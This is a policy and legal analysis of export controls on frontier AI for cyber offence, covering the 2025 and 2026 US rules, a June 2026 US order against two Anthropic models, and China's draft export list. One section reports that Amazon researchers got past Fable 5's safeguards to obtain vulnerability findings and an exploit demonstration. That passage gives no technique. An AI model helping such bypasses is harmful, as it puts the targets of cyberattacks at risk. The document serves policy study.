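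The AI Diffusion Rule's moving threshold was the amount of training compute needed to match the most capable open model. Closed models below it were exempt, on the reasoning that nobody would have a reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. If open models had improved enough, the effective threshold would have risen above 10^26 operations.

BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. It wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting customers worldwide use the models.

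### Compute as a stand-in for capability

In the rule's preamble, BIS listed cyberattacks among the dangers of AI models. It cited a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, that the models could "support powerful offensive cyber operations". BIS also listed weapons of mass destruction, military and intelligence uses, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It added that anyone with direct access to the weights might develop "AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks", and could more easily remove a model's safeguards.

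BIS wrote this 15 months before a model first completed one of the UK's cyber ranges. So at least one Wassenaar member, the US, had considered the risk well before the December 2025 plenary, which slightly weakens the explanation that the members had not yet reached the subject. But the US had stopped supporting its own rule by then, so it had little reason to propose a similar one there.

Despite the preamble, 4E091 applied regardless of what a model could do in a cyberattack. BIS relied on training compute instead, calling it "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model" and citing research showing that, for a given architecture, models generally improve with more compute. Training compute is also convenient for a regulator because developers budget it before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. BIS accepted that better measures might emerge and promised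 to consider them.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used the figure of 10^26 to decide which developers had to report to the government. BIS gave two reasons for using it in an export rule. Models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation, at 10^26 and above, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold was therefore based on the most advanced models that existed in early 2025, and BIS had not measured a point at which models become dangerous. China's draft export list of October 2026 uses the same figure.

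Training compute has obvious weaknesses as a proxy for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. BIS itself noted that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so two models with equal compute budgets can differ considerably. Further training on exploit writing may also add very little to a model's total compute while greatly changing what it can do to a network. The exemption for weaker closed models relied on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", so a model with ordinary average scores but exceptional hacking skills could have qualified.

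### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, notes that industry and US allies had protested the rule's impact. Those protests are weak evidence of objections to the weights entry in particular, because the rule also imposed worldwide licensing and national quotas on chips.

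The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some repeated or reinforced older BIS guidance.

The rules on chip sales also caused confusion. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

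For most of this period, the US control list had an entry for frontier model weights that the government had publicly promised not to enforce. When the Commerce Department acted against two named Anthropic models in June 2026, it did so by letter. On paper, the AI Diffusion Rule was at the second step of the five-step scale, a binding control on something close to autonomous cyber offence, but in practice it had little more effect than an official statement of concern, the third step.

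### What the November 2026 rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the 2025 rule, including 4E091, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and continued to apply its controls worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

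The main new control is on renting chips. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that cloud computing falls outside export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country such as Malaysia.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of those companies. The requirement also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such a customer. Operators that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such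 as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power. The main control on individual chips starts at 4,800 units, so the threshold equals 2,500 chips at that level, or fewer of the newest ones. Operators must add up the chips in linked data centres that work as one. In 2025 BIS was willing to let a customer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million units a year without a licence, because it judged that amount too small to pose a significant risk. The new threshold is less than half of that, so it can apply to companies that run advanced models as well as those that train them.

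Separately, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule's background section also lists "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among the activities that advanced AI could support, together with weapons development, algorithmic theft and disinformation. By November 2026, unlike in January 2025, public test evidence supported concern about cyberattacks. But the control works the same way whether a customer is designing missiles or attacking networks. None of the changes in the rule's summary controls model weights.

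The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The flag is therefore better evidence of what the White House and the Treasury think about AI and cyberattacks than of what licensing officials do.

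### Compute or weights

The Biden administration wanted to control both chips and weights, and developed its rule with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The Trump administration's published rules now control only chips. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would control remote access to chips, by an overwhelming majority, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

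Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical. A company that wants to train a frontier model needs thousands of chips for months, and they must be shipped, housed and powered. Weights are easier to move, and licensing does little against theft because thieves ignore licence requirements.

Chip controls can also affect future open-weight models, because a foreign laboratory that has already published its weights still needs chips to train its next model. This matters for cyber offence because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has linked the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap open models.

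The argument for controlling weights as well is that anyone who obtains a finished model no longer needs to train one. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a terrorist organisation with an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Because a single leak might be irreversible, BIS wanted to examine each transfer and require secure storage abroad. A licensing system with storage requirements can make honest companies protect their weights better, even if it doesn't catch smugglers. But it covers only exports, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States would have had no new security duties under 4E091.

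The amount of compute an attacker needs is probably the most important consideration here, and it is small enough to favour controlling weights. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on the UK's hardest cyber range cost a median of $168. Limits on renting thousands of chips may delay the next model or restrict how many attacks a group can run at once, but they will not stop someone who already has a capable model from carrying out a single attack.

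### Models A and B under the two rules

The 2025 rule would have covered Model A's weights, since A has closed weights and took 3×10^26 operations to train. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, but A would have qualified only if matching that open model took more than 3×10^26 operations. Sending A's weights to a company in India would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. But A's developer sells access through an API, so the same company could still have used A to look for flaws in other people's networks.

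Model B's public weights would have been enough to keep it outside the 2025 rule, and so would its 5×10^25 operations, which are half the threshold of 10^26. A group could have used almost as much compute again to turn B into a private hacking model and still stayed below the threshold, though the older entries on hacking tools might have applied to the result.

The 2026 rule has no entry for either model's weights. A's developer can now usually export A's weights without a licence, unless an embargo, an end-use rule or a letter from the Commerce Department prevents it. API access is mostly unaffected. If the developer runs A in the United States, it exports no chips, and an ordinary customer uses far less than 12 million units of computing power. A Chinese company that sent a very large number of requests to A in a Singapore data centre would be a harder case, because the new control covers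 indirect access to compute.

The 2026 rule affects the use of Model B only at large scale. A data centre in Malaysia might need a licence to rent American chips to a Chinese company that wanted to run thousands of copies of B or train a successor. The company could still rent a few dozen chips as before.

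## The US order of June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the United States had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The department acted through an is-informed letter rather than through the unenforced list entry for model weights.

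### The executive order and the release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers of certain advanced models to show them to the government up to 30 days before public release, so that officials can check for cybersecurity and other national security risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The scheme is voluntary, and HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. By late June, the agencies responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" had published neither the definitions nor the procedure. Because the executive order singles out advanced cyber capabilities, it is a formal flag, the third step on the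 five-step scale.

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with an attack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

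Anthropic had already done much of what the executive order calls for. It gave the government a preview of the model, and US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic warned at release that narrower ones probably existed.

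### The Amazon report and the letter

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies some of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

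The two sides disagree about what happened next. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, is reported as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the affair a misunderstanding and says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Neither that statement nor the longer one of 30 June mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model.

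The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The text that Bloomberg later published supports this. It cites a rule on military-intelligence uses but, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, does not explain which of those uses the models would serve.

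The letter defined "foreign national" as anyone without US citizenship or permanent residency, as well as companies incorporated abroad. It therefore barred a Brazilian student in Ohio on a visa from using Fable 5, but not a Brazilian with a green card. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign nationals in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

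### How serious was the jailbreak?

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic checked whether other models could produce the results in Amazon's report. It found that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these findings are right, a foreign intelligence service could have used Kimi to get the same results despite the order.

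This is good evidence about the results in the report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, since a method that gave Amazon modest results might have given someone else more. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but the company was defending its own product. Its account also changed slightly. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code in its statement of 30 June.

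The government has offered less evidence for its side. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessments. S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no technical findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports CAISI's view fairly, it is hard to see what technical judgement justified a worldwide ban at 90 minutes' notice, though officials may have thought even a strong safeguard too weak for this model.

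### The reversal and Anthropic's commitments

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this second letter did not address Fable 5. So for four days Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, was back in use at US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while the heavily filtered Fable 5 remained unavailable. This is consistent with export licensing, which has always depended on who the customer is, and the department could vet a list of named organisations but not the public.

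On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. After the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, would get Mythos 5.

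Anthropic's announcement of 30 June contains four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get earlier access to models that materially advance national security capabilities, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them during tests.
- Anthropic will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat intelligence before publication, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order set up.
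- It will assign teams and a "significant" amount of computing power to joint research.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presents these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and does not call them conditions for lifting the order. They have no legal force, and on most points they go further than the executive order, which calls only for an examination of the model before release.

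Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low for capability, because weaker models could do the same. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed measure of which jailbreaks were serious enough to act on. But the companies drafting it make or sell the models, and nothing obliges a government to accept their scores.

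### The two legal grounds

The letter of 12 June relied on one statutory provision and one regulation. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Few people would deny that a frontier model is an emerging technology, but the section is part of an export statute, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that nothing in it makes access to a model an export.

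The letter relies on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities provide a factual basis for the finding of risk.

The letter's breadth is much harder to defend. It applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented under these provisions. Just Security explains that is-informed letters usually concern dealings with particular counterparties. Deemed-export rules also normally distinguish between nationalities, because a company needs a licence to show technology to a foreign engineer only if it would need one to send it to the engineer's home country.

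The government can argue that a ban naming only China would miss a Chinese agency that wanted Fable 5, because the agency would probably use a front company in a third country. This would justify checks on customers everywhere. It is a weaker reason for banning every customer, though a temporary ban might be defensible while the department worked out what checks to require.

### Is a reply from a model an export?

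When a lawyer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in the United States, the model sends back an answer, but its weights stay on the server. The order covers this exchange only if the model or its answer counts as a controlled item and the exchange counts as sending or releasing that item.

The law best fits a model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". But a control on weights alone would affect only the people who handle them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The letter names the models rather than their weights. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter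 does not identify any such item.

Lawyers also differ on whether the letter's wording on exports covers remote use. The letter covers "sending or taking" a model out of the country in any manner, and releasing it to a foreign national. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, finds it unclear whether this includes remote use, and infers only that Anthropic thought it did. Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating API access as a release. Lutnick's letter of 26 June supports Mayer Brown's reading. It permits trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 and says that Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export the model to them, which makes little sense unless the department regarded giving access as exporting.

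For years BIS had taken a different view of cloud software, which it set out in three advisory opinions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

| Year | The situation | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A customer creates technical data on rented computers and then exports it | The company renting out the computers is not the exporter |
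| 2011 | Foreign IT staff at a cloud company can reach customers' controlled data | The company needs no deemed-export licence for them |
| 2014 | Customers run an application in the cloud without downloading it | There is no export of software |

The 2014 opinion comes closest to Fable 5, whose customers use the program without receiving a copy. The two older opinions help Anthropic less than they first appear to, because BIS wrote them about companies that supply computing power while the customer produces the technology, whereas Anthropic's own model generates the answer. All three depend on their facts, and Latham & Watkins stresses that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. Still, a private letter to one company is a strange way to abandon them, since they remained on the BIS website in June and the software industry had built its compliance around them.

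Remote access can also be an export when it reveals controlled technology, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes. An engineer in Brazil who opens a controlled design on an American server has received the design, even though the program displaying it never left the server. The government could argue that the same is true of a model's answer explaining how to break into a network.

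Rozenshtein sets out what is probably the government's best theory. Some of the model's answers may themselves be technology, because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. Customers plainly receive these answers, so the theory does not depend on whether the model itself was released. If the safeguards cannot reliably block such answers, the department might justify stopping all foreign access as a precaution. The case would then depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed from the start.

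The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter controls the models and never mentions their answers. It also argues that an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a customer might receive, which BIS has said is not a release. The existing rules on hacking tools also pose a problem. If an answer about exploits falls under 4E001.c, the US entry for intrusion software technology, the ACE licence exception already covers most exports of it. A control based on dangerous answers would therefore apply mainly to government customers in countries of concern, and would not explain why a Canadian lawyer needs a licence to use a drafting tool.

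Anthropic might also have claimed the exception for widely disseminated software, an argument the essay calls "plausible". It is easier to make for Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, than for Mythos 5. Even for Fable 5 it is uncertain, because the public could use the software but never received a copy.

Other legal powers would not have worked much better for the department. The Treasury already uses emergency sanctions law to stop some cloud services to Russia, so in that respect it reaches further than export law. But it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The department could also publish a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the control list for new items, so that every developer would know the technical threshold at which the government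 becomes concerned. An ordinary rule would answer many of the objections to secrecy and to singling out one company, but it would not settle whether access is an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on this question, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January by 369 votes to 22. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add remote access to what the Commerce Department can license. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The student in Ohio would fall within this definition as long as the server was elsewhere.

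Critics of the order argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if the department already had it. The sponsors' speeches support this argument. Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that, as the laws stand, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws did not "explicitly" cover it. The government could reply that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt, that only one chamber has passed this one, and that the debate was mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips. The bill is useful evidence of how lawmakers understood the law in January, but it cannot settle what the 2018 statute means.

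The House and Senate versions of the bill would have very different effects on an order like the one in June. IAPS reads the House text as broad enough to cover software used over the internet, and therefore models. The Senate text covers only rented infrastructure, meaning the computing power on which a customer runs its own programs, so it would not cover a subscription to Fable 5. It also applies only to governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The House text applies to any "foreign person", although one supporter, Michael Baumgartner, described the bill during the House debate as though it had the Senate text's limit. Unlike the House text, the Senate text explicitly mentions AI models capable of offensive cyber operations. Its list of dangerous uses includes training such models, according to Latham & Watkins.

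On 30 July the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. There is no public sign that the Senate has passed the new one since July. In November, BIS restricted rented computing by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, so it didn't need the bill or the June letter's reading of "export".

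### Reactions from Congress, defenders and a customer

At the July hearing Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments would then review the licence applications. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now arrives in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

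Security leaders made a more practical complaint. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* summarises it as "Access limitations put defenders at a disadvantage." Defenders objected to the 2015 draft rule on hacking tools on much the same grounds, but the objection is stronger here because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to organisations that use it to find and fix flaws. Switching it off deprived defenders of a tool that attackers did not officially have, while attackers who wanted Fable 5 for the kind of work in Amazon's report had plenty of substitutes. The damage was probably modest, since the listed US partners had Mythos 5 back within two weeks. A longer order would have harmed defenders more, particularly those abroad.

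Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it tried to limit military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its next models, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This weakens the suspicion a little, because it shows that the administration was worried about more than one company, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

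Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its own product. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export statute, and that a model's answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict.

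No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question that remains open. Courts might not review a future order either, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason to negotiate, and a customer loses its reason to sue once the service comes back.

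### What replaced the order

No public rule on models has followed the letter, and the summary of the November 2026 BIS rule doesn't include one. The letter's main successor is the voluntary review in the executive order. Kessler described the review to Congress in July as the current framework and said he expected more rules on releases. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread and said developers were now aware of them.

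The review is voluntary, but a developer that declines it knows that the department has switched off a rival's products within hours. This threat probably works best while no court has tested it. If a developer sued and a court held that API access is not an export, the department would lose much of its power over closed models, and the review would again depend on developers' goodwill.

While it was in force, the June order came closer than any earlier US export measure to the first step of the five-step scale, a binding control on the capability itself. The letter restricted two models by name but did not mention their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The evidence that officials acted because of that ability comes from Sacks, Kessler's more general testimony and Anthropic's account of what it heard. This evidence is good, but someone who read only the letter would have concluded that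 the government was worried about foreign military intelligence.

### Models A and B under such an order

A letter with the same terms would stop sales of Model A to every foreign customer on the day it arrived. This is the first measure so far that covers A as its developer sells it, through an API. Whether A's American customers kept their access would depend on whether the developer could check their nationality. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect such data, HSF Kramer reports, so a repeat of the order might be less disruptive in the US. The developer would also have to block its own foreign engineers from accessing A, unless the department granted an exemption, as it did on 26 June.

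The order would do very little about Model B. An is-informed letter binds the company that receives it. B's developer could take down its download page, but everyone who already had the weights could keep using and sharing them. The department might also lack the power to send the letter, since widely available weights probably fall outside the regulations.

A letter could work against B only before its developer published the weights, so officials would have to know about the release in advance. They could learn of it up to 30 days ahead through the voluntary review. But B's developer doesn't have to take part, and a model that ranks seventh might not count as a "covered frontier model".

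## China's draft export list of October 2026

Four months after the US order against Anthropic's models, China proposed export controls that explicitly cover AI hacking technology. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement No. 48, is a joint notice from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, dated 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

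Two of the AI entries deal directly with cyberattacks. China would ban the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for using AI to help find vulnerabilities. No other export list discussed so far names such a capability.

### The catalogue

China controls AI technology through two legal systems that only partly overlap, according to *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide for AI companies from the law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026). The Export Control Law covers dual-use items, while the Foreign Trade Law, which the catalogue falls under, covers technology exports more generally.

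CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the July 2025 edition of the catalogue. It describes the catalogue and China's two dual-use lists as the country's three main export control documents. Nobody may export the technologies in the catalogue's prohibited part. A much longer part covers restricted technologies, which exporters can send abroad with permission.

The 2023 edition of MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* gives several grounds for a ban, including national security, the public interest, public morals and human health. The notice that introduced it also assigned dual-use technology to the export control system. Vulnerability discovery is clearly dual-use, so the ministries could have put it on a dual-use list instead. Announcement No. 48 gives no reason for the choice.

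### A draft list and a duty already in force

The 40 entries are a draft, and the public could comment on them from 16 October to 15 November. The announcement also created a registration duty that took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

Under this duty, a company must register on the ministry's online system before it transfers ownership of a technology on the draft list abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets the technology's owner or controller become a foreign entity. MOFCOM can also demand registration in other cases by sending a notice. That power slightly resembles the American is-informed letter, but it requires a company to disclose an export and does not stop it. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use,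 and the expected price. The duty also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

The announcement requires registration, not a licence. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company can therefore comply with the announcement just by registering an export covered by the malicious-code entry, even though China intends to ban such exports. Other Chinese laws might still prevent the export, and the ministry would know who the buyer was.

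At least one developer has complied. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an analysis of the announcement and its annex, the Chinese AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. So MiniMax interpreted the duty as covering publishing weights for anyone to download, as well as selling them to a particular customer.

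The ministry had not published a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked its website. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, with almost two weeks of the comment period left. Adoption could come long after the comment period ends. For an earlier revision, the ministries published a draft in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023, which took effect the same day. With a similar delay, the new catalogue would be published in late 2027.

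The draft entries may also change. *因时而变*, another Han Kun analysis (段, 鲁 et al., 2024), found that the ministries narrowed or clarified some of the 2022 draft's new entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry. That revision shortened the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 and added only four. The 2026 draft would add ten times as many, so companies have much more to object to.

### The two cyber entries

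ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces a MOFCOM spokesperson's question-and-answer statement on the draft. The spokesperson listed "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" among 14 proposed bans and "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology" among 26 proposed licence requirements. Mutation here means rewriting a malicious program so that it still works but looks different, usually to get past antivirus products that recognise known code.

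The spokesperson said that most of the 40 entries have specific technical thresholds and that the annex sets out the scope of each entry. The statement gives only the names of the two cyber entries, without technical conditions, which leaves some important questions open.

It is unclear whether the ban requires autonomy. When the spokesperson explained the reasons for the AI entries, the phrase became malicious code generation "autonomously driven" by AI. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the same passage without "autonomously". If the word reflects the entry's scope, the ban would cover a system that produces and alters malware by itself, but perhaps not an assistant that writes it one piece at a time for a human attacker. If it doesn't, the ban is considerably wider.

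"AI-assisted" is an even looser term. It could cover a model that searches a program for flaws on its own, or a modest tool that helps a researcher sort through crash reports. Gallagher (2026), in *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, reported in April that the large Chinese cybersecurity company 360 was using AI to find vulnerabilities in widely used applications. 360 would probably need permission under the new entry to license the underlying technology to a bank in Singapore.

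Treating malware generation and vulnerability discovery differently makes sense. Companies have few good reasons to sell malware generation abroad, but defenders everywhere want to find flaws before attackers do. The 2013 Wassenaar entries caused trouble largely because they did not separate these uses well enough.

In practice, though, the boundary is hard to draw. A model that finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is real, and penetration testers need working exploits. If officials regard a demonstration exploit as malicious code, a good vulnerability-finding system could fall under the ban instead of the licence requirement, and its exporter would be unable to apply for a licence.

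### The ministry's reason

The spokesperson justified controlling the malicious-code technology by saying that attackers could use it against critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get around national security defences. The spokesperson said that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it, they could harm the security of both China and humanity in general. The spokesperson also said China wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

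The Chinese explanation describes the capability, the likely targets and the people who might misuse it, while the US letter of June cited a rule about foreign military intelligence and did not mention cyberattacks. Rival governments could share China's concern, because a criminal group with such a tool could attack hospitals or power companies in any country. The spokesperson said China was willing to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

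The statement is a clear formal flag, the third step on the five-step scale. If the ministries adopt the list with the cyber entries intact, the list will reach the first step, a binding control on the capability itself. The registration duty arguably qualifies as the first step already, because it is binding and applies to technology that China has listed for what it can do in a cyberattack. But it is a very weak control, since a company can export the technology once it has registered.

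### Large models and agents

The other AI entries mostly concern general technology, and several have numerical thresholds. The main ones are as follows, based on Token Runner's reading of the annex and on Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which gives the Chinese wording of two of the bans:

| Technology | Proposed rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | The developer then offers the model as a service |
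| High-performance agents | Ban | Specifically or mainly for highly sensitive uses, such as critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Large models | Licence | At least 10^26 operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top 10 |
| Advanced agents | Licence | At least 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
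| AI chip design | Licence | Chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
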